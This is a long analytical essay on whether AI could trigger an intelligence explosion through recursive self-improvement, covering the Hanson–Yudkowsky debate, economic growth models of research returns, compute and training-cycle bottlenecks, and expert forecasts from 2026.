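In a comment on another of the posts, Hanson noted that many important innovations let people change something they previously had to accept, and that each one opens up new ways to improve everything else. He asked why only changes to "our mental architecture" should count as recursive. He also doubted that modern computers made office workers only 10% more productive than their predecessors in 1950, as Yudkowsky had seemed to suggest.

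Yudkowsky answered that what matters is "reinvestable improvement", the part of a gain that goes into better tools for making still better tools. Office work contributes little to that. This is a good answer, but in giving it he gives up much of the original distinction between minds and tools. He judges a change by how much it helps with later changes, and a better tool could pass that test just as a better mind could.

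Hanson also tested the theory against history in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). He took it to predict that human culture raised growth much more than farming or industry did, and that writing and science caused the largest increases after that. By his estimates, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry all raised growth rates by similar factors. Writing can hardly have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared at many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

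Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to predict growth rates. He was interested in how fast a process finds better designs, which population figures can hide. For instance, wolves that use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better may replace all the others, but the same supply of rabbits will then feed fewer wolves. That is fair, but history can't support a theory that it can't easily count against. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect the theory to.

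Hanson's last objection is harder to answer. He argues that a system that can modify its own mind may lack the wisdom to improve it. EURISKO, for example, could edit its main control code, but its edits always caused bugs.

### Minds made of tools

Vinding and Chollet reject the distinction between a mind and its tools. Vinding thinks intelligence is "tools all the way down". In this view, RNA is a tool that built DNA, and DNA built the structures of the brain, which are also tools. Vinding considers the brain a necessary tool, but an insufficient one for almost everything people want to achieve. For example, a clever head with no arms or legs could not escape from a lion. Chollet summarizes his 2017 essay as "We are our tools", a line Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet also holds that the environment currently limits our intelligence more than the brain does.

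They are right that minds have no clear boundary. Someone who does a long calculation on paper is thinking partly with the paper. But some tools have far more uses than others. Even if we call the brain a tool, people use it at every step they take part in, whereas a lathe helps only those who cut metal. Vinding's point that brains alone are not enough is stronger, because a much better brain might still have to wait for materials or energy.

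Tim Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that brains have been part of a feedback loop for millions of years, because animals use them to choose mates and so influence the design of later brains. Yudkowsky thought this was silly, since nobody falls in love with a man because they foresee that a slight mutation in his visual cortex will make other useful mutations possible. A preference for clever partners strengthens selection for cleverness, but evolution still doesn't favor mutations for what they might later make possible.

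That seems right, but Tyler's objection about Moore's law is stronger. Tyler argues that the designers of today's machines are networks of people and machines, so the fact that human brains have not changed does not show that the designers have not improved.

The computer scientist Eric Baum argued similarly in the 2006 exchange that people discovered methods such as reasoning from axioms, passed them on through language, and thereby changed thought itself. He saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky accepted that much of our mental software could be cultural, and that a child who grew up alone might be little more capable than a chimpanzee. But he replied that a child who grows up in total darkness will be blind, and nobody concludes that light contains the instructions for a visual cortex. The bonobo Kanzi picked up some human ways of thinking from people,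 but never came close to being able to attend college.

These examples suggest that human brains and culture each achieve little without the other. If the two multiply each other's effects, improving either would help, but we can't learn how much by asking which one is really the mind.

### Writing and training code

The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) describes written language as one of the tools that people can take into their own minds, and says that it extends the range of thoughts they can have. Nautilus' *Will AI Harm Us?* adds that, with practice, people can replace many such tools with mental copies. Skilled abacus users, for example, can calculate by imagining the beads.

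Learning to read rewires part of the reader's visual cortex. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who explained that by constant brains he meant constant methods of learning, not constant connections between neurons. But it makes writing hard to classify as an improvement to the mind or to its tools, because writing changed how people think without changing the brain's inherited design.

Writing was slow to affect growth, whether we count it as an improvement to minds or to tools. People were writing by about 3200 BC, yet in Kremer's data world population was growing by only 0.06% a year in AD 1. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* suggests that deeper changes take longer to reach practical problems, so writing need not have caused a sudden jump. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any delay. A simpler explanation is that writing helped with only part of the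 work that growth required. It preserved and spread knowledge but didn't do physical work such as plowing, and for most of its history only a small minority could read.

An AI model that edits its own training code is just as hard to classify. The code is separate from the model, as a tool is, but it shapes the next model's mind. One edit might cut training time by 1%, as AlphaEvolve's did, which would hardly affect the pace of research. Another edit to the same file might make the next model much better at judging experiments, which could improve every project.

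This is also less direct than the self-improvement Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, when he wrote of an AI rewriting its own source code in memory. Most of a language model's abilities are in billions of learned numbers, which nobody can yet revise the way a programmer revises code. Large improvements usually require more training, which can take weeks or months.

### Partial and general improvement

A more useful test is whether a change speeds up every step of further improvement or only some of them. It doesn't require deciding whether something is part of the mind or a tool.

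Suppose writing code takes 35% of the time in a research project. A partial improvement makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else. A general improvement makes every step 1.5 times faster, including the experiments. The next table shows the speed of the whole project when each improvement is repeated.

| Times it happens | Partial: coding 10 times faster | General: every step 1.5 times faster |
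|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58 |

The two are almost equal after the first round and very different after the third, so a single measurement of how much AI speeds up research can't distinguish them. Researchers can instead give successive models the same project and time each step.

Farming was an improvement to tools, but it was general by this test because it fed about a hundred times as many people, who could do every job in the loop. It didn't improve the brain, and Yudkowsky thinks poor nutrition may have made early farmers think slightly worse. The twentieth-century rise in IQ scores was an improvement to minds, but it may have been only partial because it largely missed the skills that research needs.

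An improvement that speeds up every step of the self-improvement loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. If every step becomes 1.5 times faster but the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work to find, each round takes as long as the last, and growth is steady and exponential. But if only some steps improve, the others soon limit the speed of the whole loop.

AI's help with AI research still looks mostly partial. It has increased the amount of code far more than it has sped up progress, and models design experiments far better than they judge research proposals. AI is taking on more steps, though, and now runs many experiments that people used to run.

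### How the prediction has done so far

AI's measured progress has so far neither stalled nor run away. By rough estimates from METR's study, AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. People can still follow that pace, the outcome Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

He has a reasonable defense. In 2008 he compared a new AI to a baby and said it would stall at once if it had to improve itself, so programmers would have to help it improve at first. He was predicting the next stage, when the AI's own improvements are large enough to lead to more. People still choose most of the questions and decide which results to trust, so that stage may not have begun.

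The record does count against a simpler picture, in which AI adds almost nothing to its own development until it crosses a threshold and then takes off within weeks. AI has already contributed measurably while people were doing much of the work. The 1.3 to 1.6 range could be the first round of either column in the last table, and we will need at least one more round to tell which.

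## Whether removing people from the loop changes the growth

Proponents have a second reply to the historical record, which holds even if a mind is only one more tool. Once machines do the research, every improvement to the machines also increases research effort, much as more food meant more inventors in Kremer's population loop.

### The growth equation

The model is the equation from Charles Jones that Kremer used for world population. Without the constant that sets the units, it is

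dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If it is below one, twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

Suppose people do all the research and their number grows by n a year. The top of the fraction then grows by λ × n a year, and the bottom grows by β times the growth rate of A. Growth is steady when the two keep pace:

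growth rate of A = (λ/β) × n = r × n

Here r is the returns to research effort. With r = 1.5 and n = 4%, technology growth settles at 6% a year. If technology grows faster than that for a while, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows again.

Now let machines do all the research. The amount of work they do depends on how many chips there are and how much research each chip can do. Hold the number of chips fixed and let A stand for the work per chip. Research effort is then proportional to A, so A can replace L:

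growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If r is above one, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises whenever A does. This is an explosion in the strict sense, and in the model A reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is below one, the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises. If r is exactly one, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.

Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue against Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If r is below one, people would even have an advantage as researchers, because their numbers can grow independently of the technology.

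The model makes strong assumptions. It holds hardware fixed because new chips take a long time to make, treats r as constant, and assumes that research needs only thinking. Because A measures efficiency, progress means more AI researchers per chip rather than smarter ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this a labor explosion and treats it as a rough lower limit, since AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

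### A threshold that is hard to see

Research today mixes people and machines. Suppose that

effort = people^(1−a) × A^a

where a is the machine share, meaning that 1% more machine work raises research effort by a%. Effort then grows by (1−a) × n + a × g, where g is the growth rate of A. Steady growth is still r times the growth of effort, so

g = r × [(1−a) × n + a × g]

and solving for g gives

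g = r(1−a)n / (1 − ra)

The table shows the steady growth rate when the number of people grows by 4% a year.

| Machine share a | r = 1.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.2% |
| 0.25 | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 2.5% |
| 0.65 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 2/3 and above | No steady rate, growth keeps rising | Falls from 2.3% towards zero |

The gain of this loop is r × a. An extra 1% of growth in A adds a% to the growth of effort, which adds r × a% to the growth of A, and so on. At r = 1.5 and a = 0.5, the gain is 0.75, and the rounds add up to four times the original increase, following the same series that limited the self-optimizing compiler. With r unchanged, the gain reaches one at a = 2/3, and the sum grows without limit. In the right-hand column, automation lowers the steady rate because the machines' work grows more slowly than the number of people did, though effort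 would still jump once when the machines arrived.

This weakens the argument from precedent. If r is 1.5 and machines take over a quarter of the research in this sense, growth rises only from 6% to 7.2%, which would be hard to notice in real data. A long record of steady growth is good evidence that the gain has stayed below one, but it doesn't show how much more automation would raise the gain above one.

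Crossing the threshold might not look dramatic either. At a machine share of exactly 2/3, with no duplicated work, the growth rate rises by about 1.3% of its own value each year, so it takes about 52 years to double from 6% to 12%. At an AI company that doubled its research staff every year, the growth rate would double in three years.

Skeptics can answer that the threshold exists only if r is above one. For the whole US economy r is about 0.3, so no machine share would be large enough. Estimates of r can also be too high if they leave out the help that machines already gave, which makes the threshold look too low. For chips, r came out at about 5, which would put the threshold at a machine share of 0.2, but that estimate didn't count the growing power of the engineers' computers. If the machine share was 0.2 all along, effort grew by about 12% a year instead of 7%, r was about 2.8, and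 the threshold was at 0.36.

### When machines can't replace people

In this formula, enough machine work can make up for any shortage of people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

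The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) treated work as a large set of tasks that are all necessary, some of them done by machines and the rest by people. Tadepalli applies their approach to AI research. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all. For any σ below one, there is a ceiling on research effort even if machine work is unlimited. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, the ceiling is

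(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with σ = 0 | Ceiling with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

The middle column applies Amdahl's law. The ceilings in the right column are much higher because a company can do less of the scarce human work and partly make up for it with cheap machine work. Tadepalli's best guess is 0.61, but plausible values go as low as zero.

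If the share of tasks done by machines stays fixed, the ceiling rises only when the number of people does. In the example with r = 1.5, growth would speed up for a while and then return to 6% a year, whether machines did half the tasks or 99% of them. One task that only people can do is enough to stop the explosion, which is why, according to Tadepalli, Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasized full automation.

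Tadepalli's own result is less strict, because the human share never has to reach zero if it keeps shrinking fast enough. But AI also has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. Otherwise, automating each new task means moving chips from the others, and the company has no more AI labor than before.

### Estimates for AI software

Much depends on whether r is above or below one, but most estimates for software are close to one. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Tadepalli adds a new estimate and lists others by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill, all from 2025.

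| Software | Best estimate of r | Range | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
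| Several kinds | None | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mainly running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the best estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, uses 1.25 as a typical value for software.

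Chess has the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of how efficiently the program Stockfish played between 2013 and 2024, and they measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the full equation to the same data gives 0.83. Simple division is reliable only if both quantities have been growing steadily, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it adopted a neural network. The results for the other four kinds of software are much less reliable, because Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress over the whole period and measured effort by the number of authors publishing papers.

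The same methods raise doubts about the evidence that research productivity is falling. Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate, but found no statistically significant sign that the number of researchers affected productivity. Researchers and productivity rose together so smoothly that 66 yearly observations were only about as useful as three for separating the effect of more researchers from that of harder discoveries. It would be very odd if researchers had no effect, but anyone who relies on the exact value of r for the economy is assuming that they have one.

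Tadepalli's 1.07 also comes from simple division, the method that was wrong by a factor of three for chess. The efficiency of AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of AI companies about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07.

Tadepalli estimates the human share of the work from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Better software accounts for a little under half of that growth. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, judging by the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests. This gives a score of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, on a scale where an explosion needs at least 1.

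Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when AI did little of the research. The more useful finding is that knowing exactly how fast AI becomes more efficient would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else in the calculation combined.

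I trust the efficiency result more than the 3.45, which relies on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long it takes a person.

An experienced researcher may need only minutes to judge which of two research proposals is better, but people may have to keep making that judgment long after AI can complete tasks that take people much longer.

### How strong the loop is now

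Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop more directly by calculating how much each improvement in AI would have to speed up research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

1. They assume an r of about 1, because both the efficiency of AI software and the effort behind it have roughly tripled each year. Doubling research effort therefore doubles efficiency.
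2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again. That takes roughly 15% more effort per point.

The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9% per point if AI gave no help at the start. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

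These figures give a gain of about 0.56. A loop with that gain would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, but no faster. The true gain was probably lower over this period, because the researchers' estimate was probably too high and because research also needs computing power. But 9% is an average, and the latest points almost certainly helped more than the first ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out its crossing the threshold soon.

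This is more consistent with Tadepalli's results than it seems. Tadepalli calculates where the trends would lead if they continued as AI took over more of the work, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been so far.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Tadepalli's model leaves out this need for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing to train the final versions of its models, and most of the rest for experiments.

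The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.7 for thinking and 0.3 for the other inputs to research, because wages make up about 70% of research spending in general. If AI does all the thinking and the other inputs stay fixed, r has to be above 1/0.7, or about 1.4. But AI research uses far more computing than most research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With an exponent of one third, r would have to be above 3, higher than nearly every estimate in the table.

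That calculation allows more thinking to make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses companies' spending on researchers and computing to estimate whether it can. In their main model, thinking and computing power replace each other easily, so fixed hardware wouldn't prevent an explosion. Their other model accounts for the need for frontier experiments to grow with the best AI models. There, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, σ, is close to zero, so a million extra AI researchers would be mostly idle without more chips.

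Both results come from the same limited data. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could settle the question by giving teams random amounts of labor and computing power, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would work with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips.

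Proponents expect AI researchers to get more out of each chip by choosing better experiments and running smaller ones. Claude Opus 5.5's results in TasteVal support the expectation that they will choose better experiments. Running smaller ones may help less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that, for the first stage of training, better methods have improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas help mainly in large models, a company can't fully test or use them without more chips.

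### The time each cycle takes

So far the equations have treated improvement as continuous, but a new AI model arrives all at once, after months of work. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this changes the most extreme prediction. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current value:

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

If the same rule applied continuously, capability would reach infinity in the time of one cycle. When the rule is applied in steps, capability has only reached 2 by then. It then grows much faster than exponentially but stays finite, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period.

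Capability can reach infinity at a finite date (a vertical asymptote on a graph) only if the cycles also shrink quickly enough. If the nth cycle takes 12/n months, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. When each cycle takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model, the total time is finite, so capability reaches infinity even if each cycle adds only a fixed amount. Ord concludes that an asymptote depends much more on shortening the cycles than on making larger improvements in each one.

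Training a large model takes weeks or months, and faster research alone doesn't shorten that. Suppose a new generation of AI takes six months, with two months of research and four of training. If research became instant, the cycle would still take four months. If each generation doubled capability, it would double three times a year instead of twice.

Eth and Davidson considered AI that also makes its successors quicker to train. Suppose one generation takes 16 weeks and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. If this continued indefinitely, infinitely many generations would fit into 160 weeks, or about three years. But if no generation could take less than two weeks, the cycle would reach that minimum after about 20 generations and 2.7 years, and growth would then be steady.

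If each generation doubled capability, growth in this example would speed up from about 3 doublings a year to 26. That is an explosion in the strict sense, even though growth never becomes infinite. It would also be very hard to control, since 26 doublings would multiply capability by about 67 million in a year. The minimum cycle time is therefore a much stronger argument against infinite growth, which almost nobody expects, than against an explosion. A better objection is that some generations might not double capability, because a two-week training run leaves little time for large experiments.

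Ord broadly expects growth to start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate while AI shortens the cycle, continue as a much faster exponential, and level off near some limit. Nobody could tell from a few years of data whether growth would ever approach an asymptote, because that depends on what happens later. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for training.

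### The next bottleneck

Chollet would expect a shortage of something else to replace the shortage of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a "growth spurt" that later dies down. If a company's chips do useful arithmetic only half of the time, better code written by AI can at most double their output. Gains like this come early because a computer can measure them at once, and they may be weak evidence about improvements that are harder to check. Training data and permission to build data centers could also run short. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

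Proponents accept that growth will reach limits but expect some to be far away. In the simple model, a loop can go through many doublings before a new bottleneck stops it, and an explosion needs only several. They also point out that AI could help with the next bottleneck, since revenue from better models pays for more chips and data.

In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, the strengths of these loops add up. Suppose sustaining an acceleration takes a total strength of 1, and the software loop contributes 0.6, the loop through chips and data for training 0.3, and the loop through chips for research 0.2. No loop is strong enough alone, but together they reach 1.1. Showing that each loop is too weak by itself therefore doesn't rule out an acceleration. However, this acceleration would be slower than one driven by software alone, because it would depend partly on new chips.

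We can't decide between these views from history, because the size of r and the next bottleneck are facts about AI research. A skeptic who expects a new bottleneck should be able to name it and estimate how much growth would happen before it took effect. A proponent should be able to explain why r would stay above one as the easy improvements ran out.

### Forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel told Karpathy in 2025 that another jump in growth was plausible, and has since become much more confident. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence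 was at least most of a decade away.

Much of the change came from mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems there and not asked deep new questions. But Patel thinks skill at solving such problems will be worth more in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians want to understand things. Patel also cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. By one measure, the human share of AI research is falling quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

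Some readers didn't recognize this picture, including one who wrote that he used AI at work every day. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that today's models are less productive in ordinary jobs because they lack basic abilities to learn, and calls it "totally wrong" to think they could already automate all white-collar work.

Ege Erdil, who led the study of r for chess and other software and now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He discusses the question in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November. Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI research will take off within three years on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, because he thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to justify more confidence. By "take off" he means a loop that continues for many factors of ten and fits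 about ten years of progress into six months. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
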